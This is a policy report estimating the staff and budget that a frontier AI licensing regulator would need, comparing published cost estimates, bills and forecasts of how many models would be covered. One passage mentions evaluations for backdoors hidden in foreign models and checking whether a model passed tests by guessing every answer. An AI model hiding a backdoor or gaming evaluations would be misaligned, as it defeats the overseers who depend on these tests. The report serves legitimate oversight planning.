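# Estimating the staff and budget a frontier AI licensing regulator would need

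## What would the regulator do, and what must be counted to size it?

A frontier AI licensing regulator would be a public body that must give a developer permission before it trains or releases its most capable AI models. "Frontier" here means the most advanced general-purpose models, which could have capabilities dangerous to the public, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Civil aviation, nuclear power, medicines and banking have had licensing regulators for decades. Frontier AI has none as of December 2026, so there is no existing budget to consult. An estimate therefore has to start from which companies and models the rules would cover, how long a qualified person needs to judge each one, and what the staff must do between applications.

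### From application to inspection

Much regulation punishes a company after it breaks a rule, but a licence requires the company to get the government's approval before it acts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two points at which a government could require one. A deployment licence would cover wide release, much as a new drug needs approval before it goes on sale. A development licence would cover training, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally before they sell them. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) adds a third point, the data centre. For example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, OpenAI would apply for another to train a model there, and OpenAI would then apply again to offer the model to customers. A government could also issue a single licence with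 conditions on every stage. The choice matters a good deal for staffing estimates because the same model could produce one application or three.

No frontier licensing law exists to show the regulator's steps, but one American bill comes close. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced by Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have created a review office in the Commerce Department, but it never became law. The steps below follow that bill, except the last, which comes from other proposals.

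1. The developer works out whether it has a covered model, meaning one that falls within the rules. The bill drew the line at 10^26 computing operations in training, for models that are either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology and cyber operations.
2. The developer tests the model and files the results with a written notice. Staff check the file, because the clock starts only when the office accepts the notice.
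3. Reviewers assess the evidence, ask for more material where they need it and consult other agencies, all within 90 days.
4. The office gives the developer its decision within five days of finishing. If it prohibits release, it must explain why.
5. The developer can ask for a second review, which takes priority and has its own 90-day limit, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who also has 90 days. The Attorney General can go to court to enforce the law.
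6. After approval comes standing supervision, the continuous oversight of a licensed company between applications. Smith suggests licence conditions under which the developer must monitor its released model and report new dangers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for a new American agency, includes a power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

Strictly speaking, the 2024 bill describes a veto rather than a licence. It says the office "may" open a review, and it bans the release only of models the office has prohibited. If the office had been too short of staff to open a review, the developer could have released the model anyway. In a licensing system, the same shortage would delay the release.

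Reviewers under the bill would also have had less to do than reviewers of a safety case. Developers were to run an evaluation designed by the government, and staff were to mark the results against standard rubrics. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and the developer chooses the argument. A company might claim, for example, that its new model, offered through a chat service with filters switched on, gives a novice no meaningful help towards a biological weapon. It might support this by claiming that novices with the unfiltered model did no better in laboratory trials than novices with a search engine, and that the filters stop nearly all dangerous requests. A reviewer has to judge whether the trial was large enough to detect an effect, whether the testers tried hard enough to get round the filters,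 and whether the two supporting claims, if true, establish the main one. The unit for this work is the reviewer-hour, one hour that a qualified reviewer spends on an application.

### Testing, enforcing and licensing

Most published cost figures describe bodies that do not license AI. Some are for testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which evaluate models and advise but cannot forbid a release. The American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It was called CAISI until autumn 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) calls the center "tiny" and notes that it has no permanent leader.

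A government can give a testing institute much more work without turning it into a licensing regulator. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the most capable models undergo a mandatory evaluation by the American institute before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the plan provision by provision and found that the evaluator could not block anything. If it missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the institute has the capacity to keep up.

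An enforcement office mostly uses its powers after a model is released. The main example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Such an office can demand documents, investigate and seek penalties. It needs investigators and lawyers, because companies will fight those penalties in court. It can also choose its cases, so if its staff is small, it opens fewer investigations.

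A licensing regulator has no such freedom. Every application needs an answer by a date, with reasons that will stand up on appeal.

| Task | Testing institute | Enforcement office | Licensing regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Its main work | As an investigation requires | For applications, or to check the developer's own tests |
| Binding decision before release | No | No | Yes, for every covered model |
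| Deadline | At most for a report | Largely sets its own pace | For each decision |
| Inspection | With the developer's agreement | When it suspects a breach | Routine, as a condition of the licence |
| Appeals | None, since it decides nothing | Against penalties and orders | Against refusals, conditions and revocations as well |
| Litigation | Little | Over past conduct | Over past conduct and over permission to release |
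| Example | CAISSI, UK AISI | EU AI Office | None for frontier AI |

Only the licensing regulator makes a binding decision before a model is released. The enforcement office also handles inspections, appeals and litigation, but it does less of this work and has more choice over when to do it. A testing institute does almost none of it, so its budget is a poor guide to what the work costs.

Some proposals don't fit a single column. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) gives lawmakers several options for blocking unsafe models. Under one, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an outside evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the danger. Under another, it would have to sue to get a remedy. An agency with both limits would need fewer scientists than a licensing regulator and probably more lawyers.

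### Where licensing stands in late 2026

Neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union has enacted licensing for frontier models, and the US executive branch has ruled it out for now. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The government finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

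One possible exception came through trade law. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. An export licence controls transfers abroad, not permission to release. Chatham House treats the episode as part of a drift towards "ad hoc government control".

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley's bill, would bar a developer from releasing an advanced system unless it takes part in an Energy Department testing programme, though the bill sets no pass mark. It also asks the department for a later plan that would include licensing requirements. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes much further. It would pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules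 and a process for reviewing models, and developers would then need federal approval before deployment. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Its prospects improved somewhat with the November elections. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes growing support in the incoming Democratic majority, though the moderates have not committed themselves.

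Anthropic has drafted a bill too. It leaked in October, and the company promised to revise it after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but these laws fall far short of requiring a licence.

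Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected even a general AI law in early December, saying it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but they don't need a licence from the EU AI Office to release them.

### The sizing formula

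Staff numbers come in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee for a year. The calculation starts with the people who do the regulating, before any support staff:

Staff before support = (full reviews × hours each + amendment reviews × hours each) / productive hours per FTE + developers × supervisors each + fixed functions

In symbols, with S for staff before support:

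S = (R × r + A × a) / P + D × s + F

The estimate counts support staff as a share, u, of S. Multiplying the headcount by the loaded cost per person, L, gives the staff cost. Adding overhead (O), contracts (C) and computing (K) gives the yearly budget, B.

B = S × (1 + u) × L + O + C + K

The numbers in the examples below are round figures that show how each term works. They are not estimates.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
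|---|---|---|
| R | Full reviews a year | A developer applies to release a new flagship model. If the regulator refuses and the developer reapplies, that makes two. |
| r | Reviewer-hours per full review | Six reviewers spend ten weeks on the safety case at 30 hours a week: 1,800 hours. |
| A | Amendment reviews a year | The developer wants to give a licensed model control of a web browser. |
| a | Reviewer-hours per amendment | Two reviewers spend two weeks on the parts of the safety case that the change affects: 120 hours. |
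| P | Productive hours per FTE | Of 2,080 paid hours a year, leave, training and meetings take 580, which leaves 1,500. |
| D × s | Covered developers × supervisors for each | Three people follow one company all year, whether it applies once or five times. |
| F | Fixed functions, in FTE: work that does not grow with each application, such as writing standards, building tests, legal work and security | Ten people build and maintain the tests, whether two applications arrive or twenty. |
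| u | Support staff as a share of S | At 25 per cent, every four regulators bring one more person in personnel, finance or IT. |
| L | Loaded cost: the yearly cost of one employee, including benefits, premises and administration as well as salary | A salary of $150,000 plus $60,000 for the rest makes $210,000. |
| O, C, K | Overhead, contracts, computing | Secure rooms for classified work; a university laboratory's fee for a biology trial; rented chips to run the model under test. |

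Some costs could easily be counted twice. Loaded cost already includes ordinary premises and administration, so the overhead term should include only what loaded cost leaves out, such as the secure rooms. Support staff have their own term, so their salaries must not be counted again under administration. Khan points out that testing a model means running it, which costs far less than training it, so the regulator's computing bill should be much smaller than a developer's. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing facilities to be a tighter constraint than the cost of computing.

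Several of these terms depend on how the law is designed. Separate licences for training and release could double R. ControlAI proposes also licensing large data centres and the applications that other firms build on a licensed model. This would add far more applicants, though an application similar to one already licensed would be approved automatically. Appeals and lawsuits have no separate term. The lawyers who handle them are counted under fixed functions, but contested refusals also take reviewers away from new licence applications, so r has to allow for that time.

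Dividing by P assumes that work arrives evenly through the year, which may well be wrong. A review of 1,800 hours averages 1.2 FTE over the year, but it occupies six people for ten weeks. If two developers file in the same month, the regulator needs twelve reviewers at once, compared with a yearly average of 2.4. Supervisors and test-builders can fill some of the gap if they have the right expertise. An enforcement office could postpone a second case, but a 90-day limit leaves the regulator little room to delay a second review.

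## What estimates have been published, and how were they made?

American estimates of what it would cost to oversee frontier AI range from $20 million a year to $850 million. European estimates are of staff rather than money, and put the number needed at 160 or more. None of these estimates is for a licensing regulator. The American ones are for a testing institute, in one case with the added job of licensing auditors, and the European ones are for an enforcement office. They still help with the sizing formula, because a licensing regulator would also have to build and run tests, and one think tank has published enough of its working to separate testing from the rest.

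### Pricing a testing institute task by task

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated annual budgets for two versions of CAISI, the American AI testing institute, which then had about $15 million a year. It costed the many tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended for CAISI, from testing foreign models to shaping international standards. A limited centre, at $26 million, would write baseline standards and test new models for the gravest risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. An equipped centre, at $84 million, could carry out all the recommended tasks.

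The think tank sorted the tasks into four workstreams and estimated the staff for each. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI. It then multiplied the staff numbers by a standard cost per person, based on a salary of $195,200, the top step of the highest ordinary federal pay grade in Washington in 2025. To cover the employer's other internal costs, it multiplied that salary by 1.8, a figure taken from the accounts of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISSI. The result is $351,360, or roughly $350,000 a year per full-time equivalent, which is L in the sizing formula.

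The published appendix gives a cost for each workstream. Dividing by $351,360 recovers the headcount.

| Workstream of the equipped centre | Yearly cost | Implied staff | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5M | 10 | Recruit leading researchers; run hackathons; work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6M | 70 | Build tests for weapons-related abilities and for backdoors hidden in foreign models |
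| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7M | 39 | Test new models; follow foreign progress and adoption |
| Share findings, shape international standards, coordinate with industry | $10.2M | 29 | Hold meetings with companies; represent the US in standards bodies |
| Total | $52.0M | 148 | |

Each division lands within a twentieth of a whole person, so the workstream costs almost certainly contain staff and nothing else. (With the rounded $350,000 the total comes to 149.) The remaining costs come on top:

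1. Support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, add 15 to 25 people. Staff costs rise to between $57 million and $61 million.
2. A further 10 per cent for other overheads takes the sum to between $63 million and $67 million.
3. Contracts and grants add 10 per cent of that sum, and computing adds 8 per cent. The total is now between $74 million and $79 million.

The published total is "up to $84M", so these ratios leave $5 million to $10 million unexplained. Applying the same percentages to $84 million gives about 184 people, made up of the 148 in the workstreams and 36 leaders and support staff, or one for every four. The think tank may have counted some leadership and briefing posts outside its ratio. It links to a spreadsheet with the detailed costs. The gap matters less than the uncertainty over whether 148 is the right number. The same method gives about 57 people for the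 limited centre's $26 million.

The $84 million estimate for 184 people works out to a full cost of about $456,000 per person a year. Some overhead may be counted twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers internal operations and the appendix describes the extra 10 per cent only as "other overhead costs". If the multiplier already includes those costs, the total falls to about $76 million. The think tank also uses one salary for all staff, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior scientists.

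A larger doubt is whether the 70 people who develop evaluations and standards could later move to other work, such as running the tests. The think tank expects that they could, because most of the building would come early and a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. Yet the same document opens with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose skill at cyberattacks caught the federal government largely unprepared. A test that separates weak models from dangerous ones may be of little use for assessing a model two generations later. If tests become outdated that quickly, the 70 developers will have to keep building new ones and won't be free to join the 39 people running evaluations.

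The work of those 39 staff is slow. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the tools and instructions it is given, so staff have to try several setups before they know what the model can do at its best. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, because it may have failed a question that was faulty or passed one by trying every possible answer.

The headcount leaves out work that the think tank expects others to do. Tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would probably be done in partnership with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. Backdoors and resistance to attack are unsolved research problems, and outside researchers could do much of the work on them. The think tank calls its own staffing estimate for these two areas conservative. A licensing regulator could get help in the same way, but only if the other departments had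 people to spare before its deadline.

### What the $84 million leaves out

Nearly all of the 148 people belong under fixed functions, the F term in the sizing formula. The workload of those who run evaluations grows with the number of models, but the appendix does not tie their headcount to any specific number. The terms for full reviews, amendment reviews and standing supervision are all zero. Nobody on the list judges a safety case against a legal deadline, inspects a developer or defends a refusal in court.

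If staff at the equipped centre found that a new model gave novices real help with a pathogen, they would report the result, brief other agencies and perhaps improve the test. Staff at a licensing regulator might do the same laboratory work, but they would also have to decide whether to grant the licence.

A licensing regulator could cost less than $84 million, because some of that money pays for work it would not need to do, such as running hackathons and studying how quickly other countries adopt AI. The two workstreams that build and run tests employ 109 of the 148 people. With support, overheads, contracts and computing in the same proportions, they would cost about $62 million a year. That is a better starting figure for the regulator's testing work, but it is still rough, because some of the 39 monitoring staff study foreign competitors and the regulator would need lawyers and rule-writers,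 whom the think tank had no reason to count.

The Institute for Progress also gives a much larger figure, $850 million, which is what the United States would spend if its testing institute received the same share of total government spending as the British one does. This is a fair way to compare the priority the two governments give to AI testing, but the figure is not based on what the work would cost. A test of knowledge about biological weapons should cost about the same to build in Washington as in London, although the US government's budget is several times larger.

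### A dearer centre with its own secure computers

An earlier proposal for the same institute had a higher cost per person. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2025, proposed an enlarged centre called CAISI+. The memo, written by a fellow on a six-month, part-time policy programme, estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

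CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Policy and support staff would make up 25 to 35 per cent of the workforce, so the centre would employ between 107 and 231 people in total. If the lower budget goes with the lower headcount, each person costs about $540,000 to $780,000 a year, compared with $456,000 in the Institute for Progress costing.

Secure computing probably explains part of the difference. Some evaluations need a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The government would then have to keep its own copy, and anyone who stole it would have the model. Other tests use secret material, such as information on nuclear weapon design. The Federation of American Scientists memo therefore calls for a facility cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist the intelligence services of hostile states. The facility would have only 128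 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1 405B. This supports Khan's point that testing takes far less computing than training, and suggests that most of the set-up money would be spent on security.

Spread over ten years, the set-up cost adds $16 million to $28 million a year. The Institute for Progress breakdown has no equivalent item, and its 8 per cent for computing comes to less than $6 million a year. If the law lets reviewers test a model on the developer's own computers, a licensing regulator may need only a few secure rooms. If the law requires the regulator to hold the weights, the facility has to be ready before the first application arrives. According to the memo, construction would start 12 to 18 months into the programme, and the centre could not safely host models without a secure site.

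The duties proposed for CAISI+ are no closer to licensing. Its director would warn the President and the National Security Council about AI emergencies, and its researchers would work on making AI systems more reliable. The memo recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs legal authority to demand documents or access to models. The budget range is therefore for a body that would work mostly through voluntary agreements.

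### The sums in American bills

Sums in bills usually authorise spending, which means that Congress may later provide up to the stated amount. They are not cost estimates and do not have to be based on a calculation.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISSI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted more, and Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". Obernolte offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, and conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts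 the centre could hire, because the right number was also unclear.

*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed the same $100 million about three weeks earlier, for each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029. The draft and the amendment share an author, so they amount to one opinion about the right budget, and neither came with a published breakdown.

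The draft's $100 million, though, is the American sum that pays for the body most like a regulator. The centre would license independent auditors, who would check whether frontier developers follow the law and whether their safety measures are adequate. For example, an auditing firm might apply for a licence, show that it has the expertise and no conflict of interest, and then examine OpenAI's safety framework. The centre's staff would read the audit and could refer a breach to the Attorney General. They could also suspend or revoke the auditor's licence. The centre's listed duties do not include deciding whether OpenAI may release a model.

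The draft would also create some ongoing work. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days of discovering them, and staff would have to review every report. The Attorney General would handle court cases, so much of their cost would appear in the Justice Department's budget instead of the centre's $100 million. A licensing law could divide costs the same way, so budget comparisons need to account for which agency pays for litigation.

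The money would also have to cover unrelated jobs. Obernolte and Trahan list 27 duties for the centre, including labelling AI-generated content, advising on how to fight fraud and listing occupations that deserve priority in training. Under a confidentiality rule, if companies shared information with the centre as part of these duties, no government could use that information to regulate the activity it described. A licensing regulator could not work under that rule, because it would base its decisions on what applicants told it.

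The draft would let the centre charge fees, up to the cost of its work, to auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This power would suit a licensing regulator well because the regulator could use the income to hire for a rush of applications without waiting for Congress, though fees would not change the number of staff it needs. The whole section would expire after three years, which would make it hard to offer specialists a career.

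The administration's figure is much lower. The President's budget request for fiscal 2027 included $27 million for the institute, according to the Institute for Progress. Of that, $11 million would continue existing work and $16 million would expand it, paying for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress at home and abroad. The total is close to the think tank's budget for a limited centre. Officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

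### Staff targets for the EU AI Office

In Europe the argument has been about headcount. The EU AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office's staff can demand documents and, if these leave questions open, evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code and help from independent experts. They can then require the developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

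Pour Demain, a European think tank, concluded in a report that the office's planned staff and budget were inadequate for this work, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites the recommendation but does not give the calculation behind it. The figure is hard to apply to another kind of body without knowing how many developers, evaluations and investigations those 160 people were meant to handle.

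The office's workload could vary a great deal under the same law. Christoph says it could begin by sending information requests to every company that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, which would make supervision routine, or it could wait for a failure and investigate that. In September 2025, 27 companies had signed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A staff of 160 would provide about six people per company, enough for something like standing supervision. If the office waited for failures, the same staff could concentrate on a handful of large cases. A licensing regulator would need staff for routine supervision either way, and more to handle applications.

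Transformer reported in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more that year, which would make about 160 in total. Pour Demain's 160 would all supervise general-purpose models, whereas many of the office's staff work on other matters, such as international cooperation.

In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Axel Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for over 200 staff in the office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. The Commission had promised 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and Voss thought the AI rules deserved the same ambition. He also pointed out that UK AISI had over 150 staff and no law to enforce, while only about 30 people in Brussels were working on the AI Act.

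The comparison with the platform team is partly justified, because the same Commission enforces both laws, against some of the same companies, with similar powers to investigate and fine. But the figure of 200 was itself a staffing target, and nobody had yet shown that it was enough. The work also differs. Christoph describes early cases against X over content moderation, transparency reports and deceptive design, and lawyers and data analysts can do much of that work. Judging whether a laboratory trial shows that a model is safe takes other skills, and a headcount based on platform enforcement doesn't show how many staff should have them.

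The Commission's hiring plans are the closest thing to an official European figure. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to recruit 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement and partly to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new products under supervision. When enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These plans show how many posts the Commission was prepared to fund, which may be far fewer than the work requires.

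### Money and people on one scale

The Institute for Progress estimate uses a full cost of $456,000 a person. Dividing a budget by that figure gives an approximate number of staff, and multiplying a staff target by it gives an approximate budget. The European conversions are especially rough because salaries and premises cost different amounts in Brussels.

| Estimate | Published figure | Rough equivalent | Body it describes | Source of the number |
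|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee bill, in Roll Call | $20M a year | 44 people | Testing institute | Sum set by lawmakers |
| Institute for Progress, limited | $26M a year | 57 people | Testing institute | Staff by task, with unit costs |
| Institute for Progress, equipped | $84M a year | 184 people | Testing institute | Staff by task, with unit costs |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155M a year, plus set-up | 107–231 people, from its own staffing figures | Testing institute with an emergency role | Ranges for staff and secure computing |
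| Obernolte and Trahan | $100M a year | 219 people | Testing institute that licenses auditors | Sum set by lawmakers |
| Pour Demain, in Christoph | At least 160 people | $73M a year | Enforcement office | Think tank's recommendation |
| Voss | Over 200 people | $91M a year | Enforcement office | Comparison with other teams |
| Institute for Progress, at the UK's share of spending | $850M a year | About 1,860 people | Testing institute | Ratio of national budgets |

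Excluding the two smallest figures and the $850 million, the estimates range from about 107 to 231 people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the estimates draw on UK AISI. The Institute for Progress checked its staffing against UK AISI, Voss argued from it directly, and the Federation of American Scientists memo lists its initial £100 million for context. UK AISI also grew from about 150 staff in December 2024, by Voss's count, to about 250 by August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Voss's argument would have supported a larger AI Office if made eight months later, even though the law the office had to enforce had not changed.

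The range is also little help in working out how staff should grow with caseload, because none of the American estimates includes the reviewers and supervisors a regulator would need more of as cases increased.

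## How many developers and models would it cover?

The workload depends mostly on how the law defines a covered developer or model. A narrow definition would give the regulator about five companies to license, and a broad one 20 or more. A reasonable middle estimate for 2027 is 10 developers, with 20 full reviews and 40 amendment reviews a year.

### Where the law draws the line

Most legal texts decide which models to cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it is fairly easy to measure and roughly tracks what a model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and such models fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. ControlAI would require a training licence at the same level. Most American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.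 Besides the 2024 Senate bill, these include the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Trump administration dropped, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Critics of SB 1047 expected cheaper computing to bring ordinary models over the threshold, so its drafters added a second condition, that the training compute cost at least $100 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*).

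The European threshold already looks outdated. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although the Act requires it to do so when necessary. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Staff would have to examine each argument, even for models that end up exempt.

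A law could instead cover models by what they can do. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a company policy, takes this approach by defining capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and the result may be unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, places Mythos 5 below the company's threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability threshold would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

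A spending threshold is easier to check. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

### Forecasts of the number of models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would pass each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the world's total computing and worked down to single models:

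1. They projected the computing used for all AI work, which grows 4.1 times a year in the median case. This averages two growth rates: 3.4 from another forecast, with three times the weight, and 6.3 from historical data.
2. They assigned 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. They let the largest training run take between 5 and 50 per cent of each year's training compute. At 50 per cent, at most two developers can train a model that large. At 5 per cent, twenty can.
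4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 90 per cent.
5. They filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

| Models (median, with 90 per cent interval) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
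|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

A licensing regulator reviews each new model once, so its workload depends more on how many models are added each year than on the running total. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives rough estimates of 17 new models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. A regulator with that threshold would need about twice as much time to review new models in 2028 as in 2026. If the threshold moved with the largest model, the number of new models would stay at about 15 a year.

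Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell inside their intervals. That is a weak test, since they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their totals could be too high for any one country, because they include models available only in China, or too low, because a law might also cover companies that modify someone else's model.

Epoch AI, the research institute whose database they used, made its own projection a month later by a different method that starts from investment in the largest training run. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The two medians, 24 and 30, are close, but both projections rest on the same records.

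Those records have become less complete. Epoch AI's list names 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and 22 more that might have been, but it stops in mid-2025. In September 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so developers have probably trained larger models without publishing the figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but this may not mean a smaller caseload, because the report also found that developers increasingly withhold details such as parameter counts. A licensing regulator could require developers to disclose the figures, and would soon know its caseload better than forecasters do now.

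### Licensing companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should cover large developers as a whole, for three main reasons. First, training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 operations, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it used more compute on each answer. Second, training compute is becoming harder to define. If a company uses one model to generate training data for another, lawmakers have to decide whether the first model's compute counts. Third, some risks don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

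Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach also avoids having to define a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust existing models, and a rule that treated every adjusted model as new would be unworkable. Instead, a covered company would report at regular intervals on what its models can do and how it has tested them, and report major decisions in between.

If coverage depended on company spending, the regulator would need staff to oversee a handful of firms rather than dozens of models. In the sizing formula, effort would shift from full reviews (R × r) to standing supervision (D × s). The budget would be much easier to plan because supervision grows only when another company crosses the spending threshold.

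The approach fits disclosure better than licensing, though. A company can report on all its models together without saying where one ends and the next begins, but a regulator that grants permission has to specify what the permission covers. If it licenses the company and lets the company release any model, it gives up approval before release. If it requires approval for decisions that bring "a substantial capability gain", it needs staff to judge which ones do, a problem similar to deciding which models count as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on licensing. They also concede that a spending threshold could miss dangerous models from smaller firms if such capabilities spread.

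A law could use spending to decide which companies it covers and capability gains to decide which of their releases need a full review. The number of reviews would then depend on how often those companies release a more capable model.

### What three developers released in a year

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together made at least 32 releases of general-purpose models and their close variants between December 2025 and early December 2026, excluding separate image and audio products. Here, a release counts as needing a full review if it clearly advanced the developer's most capable line, and as an amendment if it was a smaller model or an update.

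| Developer | Releases | Full review | Could be either | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12 | 2: Mythos Preview; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 5: Opus 4.6, Opus 5, Opus 5.5; the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of Fable and Mythos | 5: Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 |
| Google | 12 | 2: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon | 2: Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon | 8: Gemini 4 Hydrogen and seven Flash or Flash-Lite models |
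| OpenAI | At least 8 | 2: GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 2: GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 addenda or updates |
| Total | At least 32 | 6 | 9 | 17 |

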